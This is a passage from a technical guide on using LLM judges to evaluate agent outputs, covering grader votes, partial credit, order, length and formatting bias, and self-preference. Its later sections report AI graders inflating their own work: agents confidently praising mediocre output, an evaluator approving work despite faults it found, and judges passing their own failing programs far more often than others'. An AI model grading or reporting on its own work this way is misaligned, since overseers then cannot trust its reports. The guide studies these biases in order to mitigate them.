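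*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same model, using LLMBar, a test of whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Under a standard formula for correlated measurements, *k* votes with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Five votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.3 at 0.7.

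One vote is therefore enough for most assertions, but three to five make sense if a grader's verdicts change noticeably between runs. When the votes split, the company can send the case to the accountant instead of accepting the majority verdict.

### One verdict on the whole run

Grading each criterion separately doesn't always beat asking one question about the whole run. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared both approaches on smartphone tasks. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and the annotators settled disagreements through discussion.

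The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. Five methods came from earlier work, and some were elaborate. The essential-states method, for example, uses a model to divide the task into necessary sub-goals, checks each against the screenshots and passes the run only if all are met. The sixth was a simple baseline in which the model receives the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, then gives a verdict.

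The simple baseline had the highest accuracy with three of the five models, reaching 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. With the other two, it was within 1.2 points of the best method. Its lead over the runner-up was never statistically significant, but no elaborate method was significantly better than it. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 18,800 for the essential states method.

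The essential-states method did poorly, with 78.1% accuracy on GPT-5-mini. When it passed a run, it was right 92.3% of the time, but it passed only 63.8% of the successful runs. A model wrote the sub-goals and a run had to meet every one, so one unnecessary or misjudged sub-goal was enough to fail a successful run. Requiring only 80% of the sub-goals raised accuracy to 81.2%.

Qin and colleagues found some advantage in grading criteria separately. Their checklists, which a model wrote from each task's instructions and official tests, matched human judgements of which of two runs had progressed further 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a single overall score. The checklists were also slightly better at telling passing runs from failing ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues tied every item to a quotation from the task, whereas the essential-states judge generated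 its sub-goals from a one-line instruction. A list of criteria therefore seems to improve accuracy only if the criteria are good.

MobileJudgeBench also shows how grading errors distort a ranking. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 entries by success rate, counting each agent on each source benchmark as a separate entry. Changing the judge moved entries by up to 13 places. The most accurate judge's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human ranking, compared with 0.69 for one judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the runs that the Claude-based judge passed, 91% had succeeded, but it rejected a third of the successful runs.

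Across the 30 judges, overall accuracy correlated strongly with how well a judge ranked the agents (0.89), but the share of passes that were correct did not correlate with it at all (0.00). A company that works only on eliminating false passes may still choose the wrong version of its agent, because false fails can affect one version more than the other.

Whether a judge's errors are mostly false fails or false passes also depends on the model it uses. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five earlier methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails. In one of these, the agent created the right folder and then left the screen, and the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were false passes, such as accepting any car park when the task asked for the nearest.

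Asking the judge to rate its confidence did not help find these errors. With every model, the baseline reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts and never reported low confidence.

### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether an assertion is true. For example, if the coordinator cut off a long transcript, the grader can't tell whether the agent searched the ledger before adding the last invoice. Anthropic's guide recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. Skill-creator instead fails any assertion the grader can't verify. Its `passed` field can only be true or false, but the grader can mention the problem in its evidence and in its criticism of the assertions.

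Marking unverifiable assertions as failed is safe when deciding whether to trust one output, but misleading when measuring how good the agent is. If the coordinator cut off 40 of the 300 transcripts, the company would see 40 failures to search the ledger and might rewrite instructions that the agent was already following.

Qin and colleagues let their judge answer yes, no or abstain, then left the abstentions out of the score. When they counted every abstention as a "no", the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.34 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the original rule anyway, because a lack of evidence doesn't show that a run failed. Under this rule, a run with one "yes" and nine abstentions would score 100%, so they also report the share of criteria that the judge could decide. On logs from SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of criteria,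 and in 58 of 74 pairs of a successful and a failed run, both runs received the same score.

*ShellBench* marks a run "unresolved" if no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous. An unresolved run does not count as a pass, but it stays separate from the failures. This sensible compromise lets a team see when the real problem is missing evidence, and then save fuller transcripts or reword the assertion.

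### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Skill-creator gives partial credit to runs, as Anthropic advises, but not to individual assertions. Its grader's rule, "No partial credit", means that each assertion must pass or fail as a whole. The summary then divides the number of assertions passed by the total, so the invoice run in the record above scores 0.67. Skill-creator's "pass rate" averages these scores across runs, so it can be much higher than the share of runs that passed every assertion.

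In practice, partial scores are much higher than strict ones. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of checks on average but completed only 68.3% of tasks. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Flash completed more tasks than the small model EvoCUA-8B (16.4% against 10.9%) but passed slightly fewer checks (37.0% against 38.1%). In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests agents on research work, partial scores were 21.7 to 35.9 points higher than strict ones. Runs that scored zero under strict grading still passed 52% to 66% of their checks on average.

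Partial credit can show changes that a strict score misses. Qin and colleagues compared 879 pairs of failed runs, with one run in each pair using a skill and the other not. With the skill, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. A developer can look at which criteria changed to find out what the skill does. But the rises and falls nearly balance, so many of them may come from ordinary variation between attempts rather than from the skill.

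Useless work can also get a high partial score. In one task, the agent had to build a software package and serve it from a local package index. It got the package's name, version, import and function right, for 4 out of 6 points, but it never built a distributable package or started the server. Similarly, a spreadsheet with four correct totals out of five might score 80%, but a clerk who doesn't know which total is wrong has to check them all.

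*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports both the average partial score and the share of attempts that met every requirement. Failing a mandatory requirement reduces an attempt's partial score to zero. The two measures can favour different agents. On the multi-turn tasks, which Claude Opus graded, Opus had the most full passes but Gemini had a slightly higher average score (0.571 against 0.566), although that difference is too small to be conclusive.

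The invoice company could adopt the same scheme. Getting the totals right, searching the ledger and leaving old rows unchanged would be mandatory, while clear headings and a helpful note would earn partial credit. The company would use the share of runs that met every mandatory assertion to decide whether to release the new instructions, and the partial scores to see where the remaining runs fell short.

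## Comparing two outputs blind

When both versions of the invoice agent pass every assertion, the grader gives both 100%, so the scores don't show which is better. A comparator checks the two outputs side by side and can still detect that only one has a note a clerk can act on.

### The comparator's procedure

Once the coordinator has tossed a virtual coin to label the outputs A and B, the comparator follows its instruction file, Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent*, which sets out these steps:

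1. The comparator reads both outputs, including all relevant files if they are folders.
2. It works out what the task requires and what would separate a good output from a poor one.
3. It writes a rubric with two parts. The content part covers qualities such as correctness, completeness and accuracy, and the structure part covers organisation, formatting and usability. The comparator adapts these to the task, so a PDF form might have a criterion for the alignment of its fields.
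4. It scores each output from 1 to 5 on every criterion, averages the scores within each part, then averages the two parts and converts the result to a mark out of 10.
5. It checks any assertions it has received against both outputs.
6. It chooses the output with the higher rubric score. Assertion pass rates are secondary evidence, and the comparator declares a tie only if the outputs are truly equal.

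Structure counts for half the mark, so a polished output with a serious error can beat a correct one. Suppose spreadsheet A looks polished but has one wrong total, which would make the company underpay a supplier. It might score 3, 5 and 3 for content and 5 on every structure criterion, for a mark of 8.7. Spreadsheet B has correct figures and plain formatting, so it scores 5 on every content criterion and 3 on every structure criterion, for a mark of 8.0. A wins despite failing the assertion about totals, because the rubric score takes priority over assertions. The company can prevent this by comparing only pairs in which both outputs pass every mandatory assertion.

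That rule also deals with another limit of comparison, that the winner may not be good. If both outputs fail, the comparator must pick the one that "fails less badly".

Folder names can reveal the version to the comparator too. It receives the paths to the outputs, and in skills.sh's copy the folders are called `v0` and `v1`. Its instructions tell it not to guess which skill produced which output, but neutral folder names are safer.

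In the early design, three comparators vote. They appear to see the two outputs in the same order, because the folder layout has a single file of label assignments for all three verdicts. The instructions don't specify whether each comparator judges a different pair of runs. If all three judge the same pair, their votes don't show how the versions would compare on another attempt. The September copy at Public Agent Wiki drops the vote from its main instructions and describes a single independent agent.

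### The order of presentation

Anthropic presents blind comparison as a way to find out "whether a change actually helped". Hiding the version names stops a comparator from favouring the version it expects to be better, but the comparator still sees one output before the other.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this effect. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three judge models then compared the two answers in both orders.

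| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The test was hard because the same model wrote both answers and even people could not always tell them apart. A development team faces the same difficulty when it compares two similar versions of an agent.

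When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. Its earlier preference for the first answer was partly due to the name "Assistant A", so even A and B are not fully neutral labels.

Many newer judges do much better, but they vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to April 2026. If every MT-Bench pair is judged in both orders, an unbiased judge gives the first answer half the wins. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning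 in GPT-5.4 and several other models, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

Results for one kind of text may not hold for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in that study, but when Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had it compare summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge*, it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) its majority verdict went to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

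All these tests put two short texts into one prompt. A comparator that opens folders of files may behave differently, so the invoice company should swap the order of its own outputs and count how often the verdict changes.

Two separate runs of the same version make a better test of a comparator's position bias than two identical copies of one output. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, but the judges that did so badly in 2023 also called identical answers a tie. A comparator can easily recognise two copies of the same text, so its result on them tells the company little about how it would compare two similar spreadsheets.

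### Length, formatting and familiar style

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then added the reworded list before the original in the same answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

Recent studies disagree about whether length still affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every judge) between the difference in length and the verdict. Soumik tested 50 pairs in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts, and found that some judges strongly preferred the longer answer and others the shorter one. He also compared plain prose with markdown (a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text) versions of the same content. The table shows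 how much more often each judge chose one kind of answer than the other, in percentage points.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a strong preference for longer answers in Soumik's study and none in the study by Norman and colleagues. A likely reason is that MT-Bench answers differ in many ways, so length seldom decides the verdict, whereas Soumik's pairs differed in little besides length. Soumik's result is therefore more relevant to a team whose two versions both pass every assertion. The judges did respond to quality, though, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time when the shorter one was a truncated copy that had lost real content.

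Easier reading doesn't fully explain the preference for markdown. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to measure the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a team with a newer model should repeat the test.

Skill-creator's comparator could be open to the same effect. It is told not to favour an output for its style, but also to treat "professional, polished" formatting as a sign of excellence. If the new invoice instructions happen to make the agent put its notes in bullet points, the new version could win many comparisons for that reason alone.

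Soumik recommends converting both outputs to the same format before comparing them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict cut the preference for markdown from 68 to 49 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 76 to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting the format is the most reliable of these measures, unless the company is trying to improve formatting. The company can't equalise length without changing the content, but it can count how often the longer output wins and read a sample of those pairs.

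Some traces of style remain after any conversion. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges may favour text that is more predictable to them over text that is factually better. This could contribute to a judge's preference for its own model's writing. That preference tends to be stronger when the judge compares two outputs than when it scores each one separately.

### Why three votes can enlarge a bias

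As with graders, majority voting doesn't correct a consistent mistake by comparators. If they all see the outputs in the same order, voting either increases their bias toward one position or leaves it about the same. Suppose two spreadsheets are equally good, and each comparator picks the first one with probability 0.65. If the comparators vote independently, the first spreadsheet wins 72% of the time with three comparators and 76% with five. Repeated votes by one model are often nearly identical, in which case the figure stays close to 65%.

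Repeatability does not reveal order bias either. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and the strongest order bias of all 21 judges.

Randomly assigning the labels helps over many tasks. If the coordinator tosses the coin separately for each of the 50 invoice tasks, each version comes first about half the time, so position bias favours neither on average. But the bias still adds noise that hides real differences. A comparator that always picked the first output would give each version about 25 wins, however much better one of them was. On a single task, the bias can't average out, and the coin toss can decide which version the coordinator keeps.

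### Judging both orders

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose that the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An output wins only if it wins both times, and any disagreement counts as a tie. The table shows the results of this method and the alternatives for two equally good outputs, X and Y, when each comparator picks whichever output it sees first with probability 0.65 and never declares a tie itself.

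| Method | X wins | Y wins | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One comparator, X first | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Three comparators, X always first | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Three comparators, X first for two of them | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Two comparators, one in each order | 22.75% | 22.75% | 54.5% |

Only the last method treats X and Y equally on every task. Three votes don't, because they can't be split evenly between the two orders.

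Running the comparison in both orders takes twice as many calls as running it once, and it discards some correct verdicts. Suppose X is better than Y, and a comparator picks X 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. A single comparison in a random order is right 80% of the time. With both orders, X wins 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), Y wins 3% (0.1 × 0.3), and the other 34% are ties because the two verdicts disagree. The company gets fewer verdicts, but about 95% of them are correct.

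Ties can be common. In *WARP* (2026), tie rates ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 called 32.8% of comparisons ties with a minimal prompt, but only 12.5% when the prompt required a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. That combination also raised its agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%. Skill-creator's comparator already writes a rubric before it chooses, and these results are a good reason to keep that step.

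Soumik advises against judging a pair in both orders when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, the method lowered accuracy for all five judges, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. But his scoring counts a tie as an error whenever people preferred one answer. A tie can miss an improvement, but that is usually less harmful than shipping a worse version, so the company should accept the lower accuracy when deciding on a release.

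Ties are also informative, but skill-creator discourages them by instructing the comparator to "be decisive". Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that verdicts without ties cannot show how many pairs were equal. Suppose the new version wins 60 of 100 comparisons. It may be better on 60 tasks and worse on 40, or it may be better on 20 and worse on none, with the comparator splitting the 80 equal pairs evenly between the two versions. The company should remove that instruction and let the comparator call ties freely.

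When a comparison ends in a tie, the early skill-creator instructions suggest running more comparisons or choosing the more efficient version. If the two versions of the invoice agent produce equally good spreadsheets, the company may as well use the one that needs fewer tokens.

### Comparing an output with a damaged copy

Swapping the order of two outputs tests whether a comparator is consistent, but not whether it is right. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests correctness without human labels by damaging a good output, so that the better of the two is known. The judge sees the original and the damaged copy in both orders, and should choose the original each time.

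For text, KC removes sentences, shuffles them, changes numbers, deletes names or adds repeated sentences. Adding repeated sentences makes the worse text longer, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length. The results cover one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 10 original texts in each of four languages. In English, the model chose the original in 81.5% of its non-tied verdicts. It chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 padding tests (7.5%) in English and 10 of 40 (25%) in Hindi.

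An average win rate can hide unstable verdicts. In English, the original text's win rate was only 7 percentage points higher when it came first than when it came second, but the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for just 63% of pairs. Many changes in one direction had cancelled out changes in the other, so a team should record both figures.

BabelJudge extends the method to agent transcripts. It starts from a correct transcript and makes one of nine changes:

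- It alters the value of an argument in a tool call, removes a required argument or adds a meaningless one.
- It replaces a tool's name with the wrong one, or inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- It removes a step, changes a tool's result or cuts the transcript off halfway.
- It repeats steps, which makes the transcript longer without adding anything.

The benchmark then measures how often the judge prefers the correct transcript overall, how often it does so when the other transcript contains an invented tool call, and how often it chooses a transcript padded with repeated steps. KC reports no results for these agent tests, so they don't yet show how well judges detect such faults. Some changes may also be harmless. If a missing step was unnecessary, the damaged transcript is just as good as the original.

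Skill-creator's comparator reads output files, not transcripts, but the same idea works for spreadsheets. The company could swap two totals in a correct sheet or add a page of repeated notes, then check that the comparator prefers the original whichever file it reads first.

### Pairwise comparison or separate scores

Instead of using a comparator, a pipeline can have a grader score each output separately and then compare the scores. Zheng and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-4. Each method agreed with human experts on about 85% of the pairs where neither GPT-4 nor the expert called a tie, slightly more than the 81% to 82% agreement between two experts. But direct comparison is better at finding small differences. It yielded about 860 such pairs, against 739 to 776 for separate scoring, because separate scoring often gave both outputs the same score.

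Blind comparison doesn't reliably find small differences in quality. For individual pairs of models, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from nearly 100% when one model was much stronger to about 70% when the two were close. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares different set-ups of a question-answering system. Changing the judging protocol didn't alter its broad tiers of good and bad configurations, but it did change the rankings within them.

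Scoring runs separately takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair of versions when there are many versions. For two versions of the invoice agent, with 50 tasks and three pairs of runs per task, the company needs 300 comparisons if it judges each pair in both orders, and a grader would also score 300 runs. For ten versions, a grader would score 1,500 runs, but comparing every version with every other would take 45 pairings and 13,500 comparisons.

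Pairwise results can also be circular. A comparator may prefer version 2 to version 1 and version 3 to version 2, yet prefer version 1 to version 3. Scoring each version separately cannot produce such a circle, because numbers always have an order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circles among sets of three models answering the same instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a circle when the models differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were.

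The circles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and both orders. Nevertheless, the size of each model's lead depended on its opponent, so a ranking based on wins against one fixed baseline changed when they chose another baseline. They got more stable rankings by comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This gives each version *i* a strength *β*ᵢ, chosen so that the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible:

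Probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ))

A lead of 0.62 in strength corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. The correlation between the resulting ranking and one based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, a small gain that required many more comparisons. A variant compares a new model only with opponents close to its estimated strength, so adding a model to a list of 20 takes 5 opponents instead of 19.

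Skill-creator's early improvement cycle compares each new version only with the best so far. After several rounds, the current best may never have been compared with the user's original version, and a series of narrow wins doesn't guarantee that it is better than the original. Before replacing the old invoice instructions, the company should compare the final version directly with the original on tasks it did not use during the revisions.

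## When a model grades its own work

The easiest grader for the invoice company to use is the model that already runs its agent. That choice risks *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than equally good outputs from other sources.

The harm this does depends on what the company is comparing. If the old and new instructions run on the same model, a lenient grader inflates both pass rates, so the difference between them is less distorted. If the company is choosing between an agent built on Claude and one built on GPT, a grader from either family could decide the result by favouring the agent built on its own family.

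### What the grader shares with the executor

A model can grade its own work in three ways. The same model can do the task and then grade it in one conversation, or the coordinator can start a fresh copy of that model or use a related model from the same developer to grade the work. The table adds an unrelated model for comparison.

| Grader | Executor's context | Blind spots | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
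| Same conversation | All of it | The same | The same |
| Fresh copy of the same model | Only what the coordinator passes on | The same | The same |
| Related model | Only what the coordinator passes on | Many in common | Similar |
| Model from another family | Only what the coordinator passes on | Fewer in common | Different |

Suppose the agent enters 1,000.00 for invoice 1187 because it took "total" to mean the amount before tax. If the model grades the spreadsheet in the same conversation, its context already contains that reading, and it will probably check the cell against it. A fresh copy of the model has to read the invoice again and may get it right. But if the model often misreads this supplier's layout, the copy is likely to repeat the mistake, and a related model may too. A model from another family has the best chance of noticing the error.

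### Grading in the same conversation

Skill-creator has the model grade its own work when it can't start sub-agents. According to the copy at skills.sh, grading is then less rigorous because "the same context that executed the task also grades it".

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes building a system in which Claude designs web pages and writes whole applications. When he asked agents to evaluate their own work, they praised it confidently even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no software test can determine whether the work is good.

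Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, but the evaluator was still too generous. In early runs it found real faults, then concluded they were unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

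He also compared a single agent with the full system on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's controls, while the full system produced one he could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate grading, because the full system also had a planning agent that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. The post is one engineer's experience and gives no error rates for the evaluator. Its advice is still plausible, and giving the evaluator a fresh context takes little effort.

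When skill-creator starts a separate grader, it solves only the problem of shared context. Its main instructions don't specify a grader from another model family, so the grader will usually be another copy of Claude.

### Recognising one's own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, is the best-known early evidence that a fresh copy of a model can be biased. They had language models judge summaries of news articles, and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. A model might therefore still respond to its own style in a text it has no memory of writing.

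A correlation of this kind doesn't prove bias. A strong model may prefer its own summaries to a weaker model's because they are better. To separate the two explanations, researchers need outputs they know are wrong.

### How often a judge passes its own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks with known answers. Twelve models produced outputs and then judged one another's, criterion by criterion. For a judge *J* and a model *G* that produced the outputs, the false-pass rate is:

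*F*(*J*, *G*) = criteria that *G* failed but *J* marked as met / all criteria that *G* failed

This equals one minus the judge's specificity on that model's outputs. The self-preference ratio divides the judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its average rate on the outputs of unrelated models:

Ratio = *F*(*J*, *J*) / average of *F*(*J*, *G*) over all unrelated models *G*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient towards every model also scores 1, because its leniency appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

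The researchers used three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to it, and only two were clearly above 1 once the researchers allowed for chance.
- LiveCodeBench asks for computer programs. The judge had to decide whether each program would pass each of its hidden tests. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 highest at 20.2.
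- HealthBench contains medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. Ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, and four judges were clearly harsher on their own failures than on other models'.

HealthBench has no answers known to be correct, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models from different families as the reference. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, the scores it gave itself were 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than the reference, enough to change the order of leading models. The true bias may be larger, because the reference panel included a model from GPT-5's family. Removing that model raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

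Graders showed a similar bias towards related models. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own programs and 1.62 for those of Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching the grader from one Claude model to another may therefore reduce the bias very little.

Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two outputs side by side than when they graded criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own output more easily when another model's output appears beside it. They compared the two methods only on IFEval, and left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. The result is still a reason to choose the comparator more carefully than the grader.

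More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. With low, medium or high reasoning effort instead of the default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%. Its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, although the estimates are imprecise.

### How a judge can be 97% accurate and still favour itself

GPT-5 had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench and also the highest accuracy. The rates behind the ratios explain how both can be true.

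| Judge | Overall accuracy | False passes on its own programs | False passes on unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's programs failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. It judged about 68,000 results across all twelve models, so these 128 errors are roughly 0.2% of its verdicts and hardly affect its overall accuracy.

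The effect on GPT-5's own score is also modest. If GPT-5 made no other grading mistakes, the 128 false passes would raise its pass rate from 94.1% to 96.3%, so a ratio of 20 can mean a shift of about two points. That error is small for a rough estimate of quality, but it could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. It matters even more when the company wants to find the remaining faults, because the grader misses more than a third of them.

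A low ratio doesn't make a good grader either. Gemma 3 12B is almost perfectly impartial, but it passes about 60% of failing programs whether or not it wrote them. Qwen 3 235B rarely passes a failing program, so nearly all its errors must be good programs it rejects. A team should check the two false-pass rates as well as the ratio.

The figure of 20 is less precise than its published interval of 16.6 to 24.6 suggests, because the interval treats every test as independent evidence. Each problem has about 32 tests, so one faulty program can fail many of them, and the 337 failures may come from only a few dozen programs.

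### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

A good model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. If so, a high false-pass rate on its own work could reflect difficult cases and not favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate these causes:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
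2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that independent judges preferred the reference answer.

Suppose a judge can't tell which of two invoice totals is correct and picks at random. It will pick its own wrong total half the time, which looks like strong self-preference, but it will also pick another model's wrong total half the time, so the difference between the two rates is zero.

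Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured exceeded the control. About half the results lost statistical significance. The table gives a few examples, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge and task | Chance of voting for its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer |
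|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last two rows come from a repeat of the Panickssery study. When their own summaries were worse than the reference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for them than for another model's inferior summary. The early result may therefore reflect uncertain judging more than self-preference. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, so these two rows are less reliable than results on questions with known answers.

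Most of the judges were old by 2026 standards, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5. The larger ones often kept a clear self-preference after the correction, as the first two rows show. The average of 10.4% may therefore be too low for today's strongest judges.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that across 20 models, greater ability was often either unrelated to self-preference or associated with more of it. They paired answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of 10, then measured how often each judge chose its own.

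### How far the two results conflict

Roytburg and colleagues attribute nearly 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, while Pombal and colleagues report that GPT-5 is 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of other models. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the figures use different baselines. The 90% is a share of all of a judge's votes for its own wrong answers, including those it would cast by guessing. Pombal's ratio is already relative to how the judge grades other models' failures.

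If a judge wrongly passes its own work at *r* times its rate for others' work, the excess makes up 1 − 1/*r* of the false passes on its own work. The median judge on IFEval had a ratio of 1.07, so its excess was about 7%. Roytburg and colleagues found 10.4%, so the two studies roughly agree for typical judges on simple checks.

The two studies disagree about strong judges of code. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that better models' mistakes are harder to judge, which supports part of Roytburg's explanation. But when they looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5's ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. By the same conversion, GPT-5 would still have given itself 82% to 92% fewer false passes at the rate it gave them to the other model.

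This check used only about 200 to 250 tests for each pair of models, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5's mistake may be harder to spot than Claude's. The original ratio of 20 therefore probably overstates GPT-5's self-preference, but difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. Running Roytburg's replacement test on current models would be the best way to determine the size of the effect.

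The invoice company doesn't need to wait for that answer. Roytburg's method measures whether a judge favours its own wrong answer over another model's, but the company needs to know whether its grader will catch the agent's mistakes. Even a judge with no self-preference can grade its own work poorly, because it often lacks the knowledge that would have prevented the mistake. On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5 72B had answered wrongly, its average chance of voting for another model's wrong answer was still about 43%.

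### Labels and hidden names

Roytburg's test varies the answer and keeps the judge the same. Two later studies varied what the judge knew about the answer's author and reached different conclusions about whether hiding that information helps.

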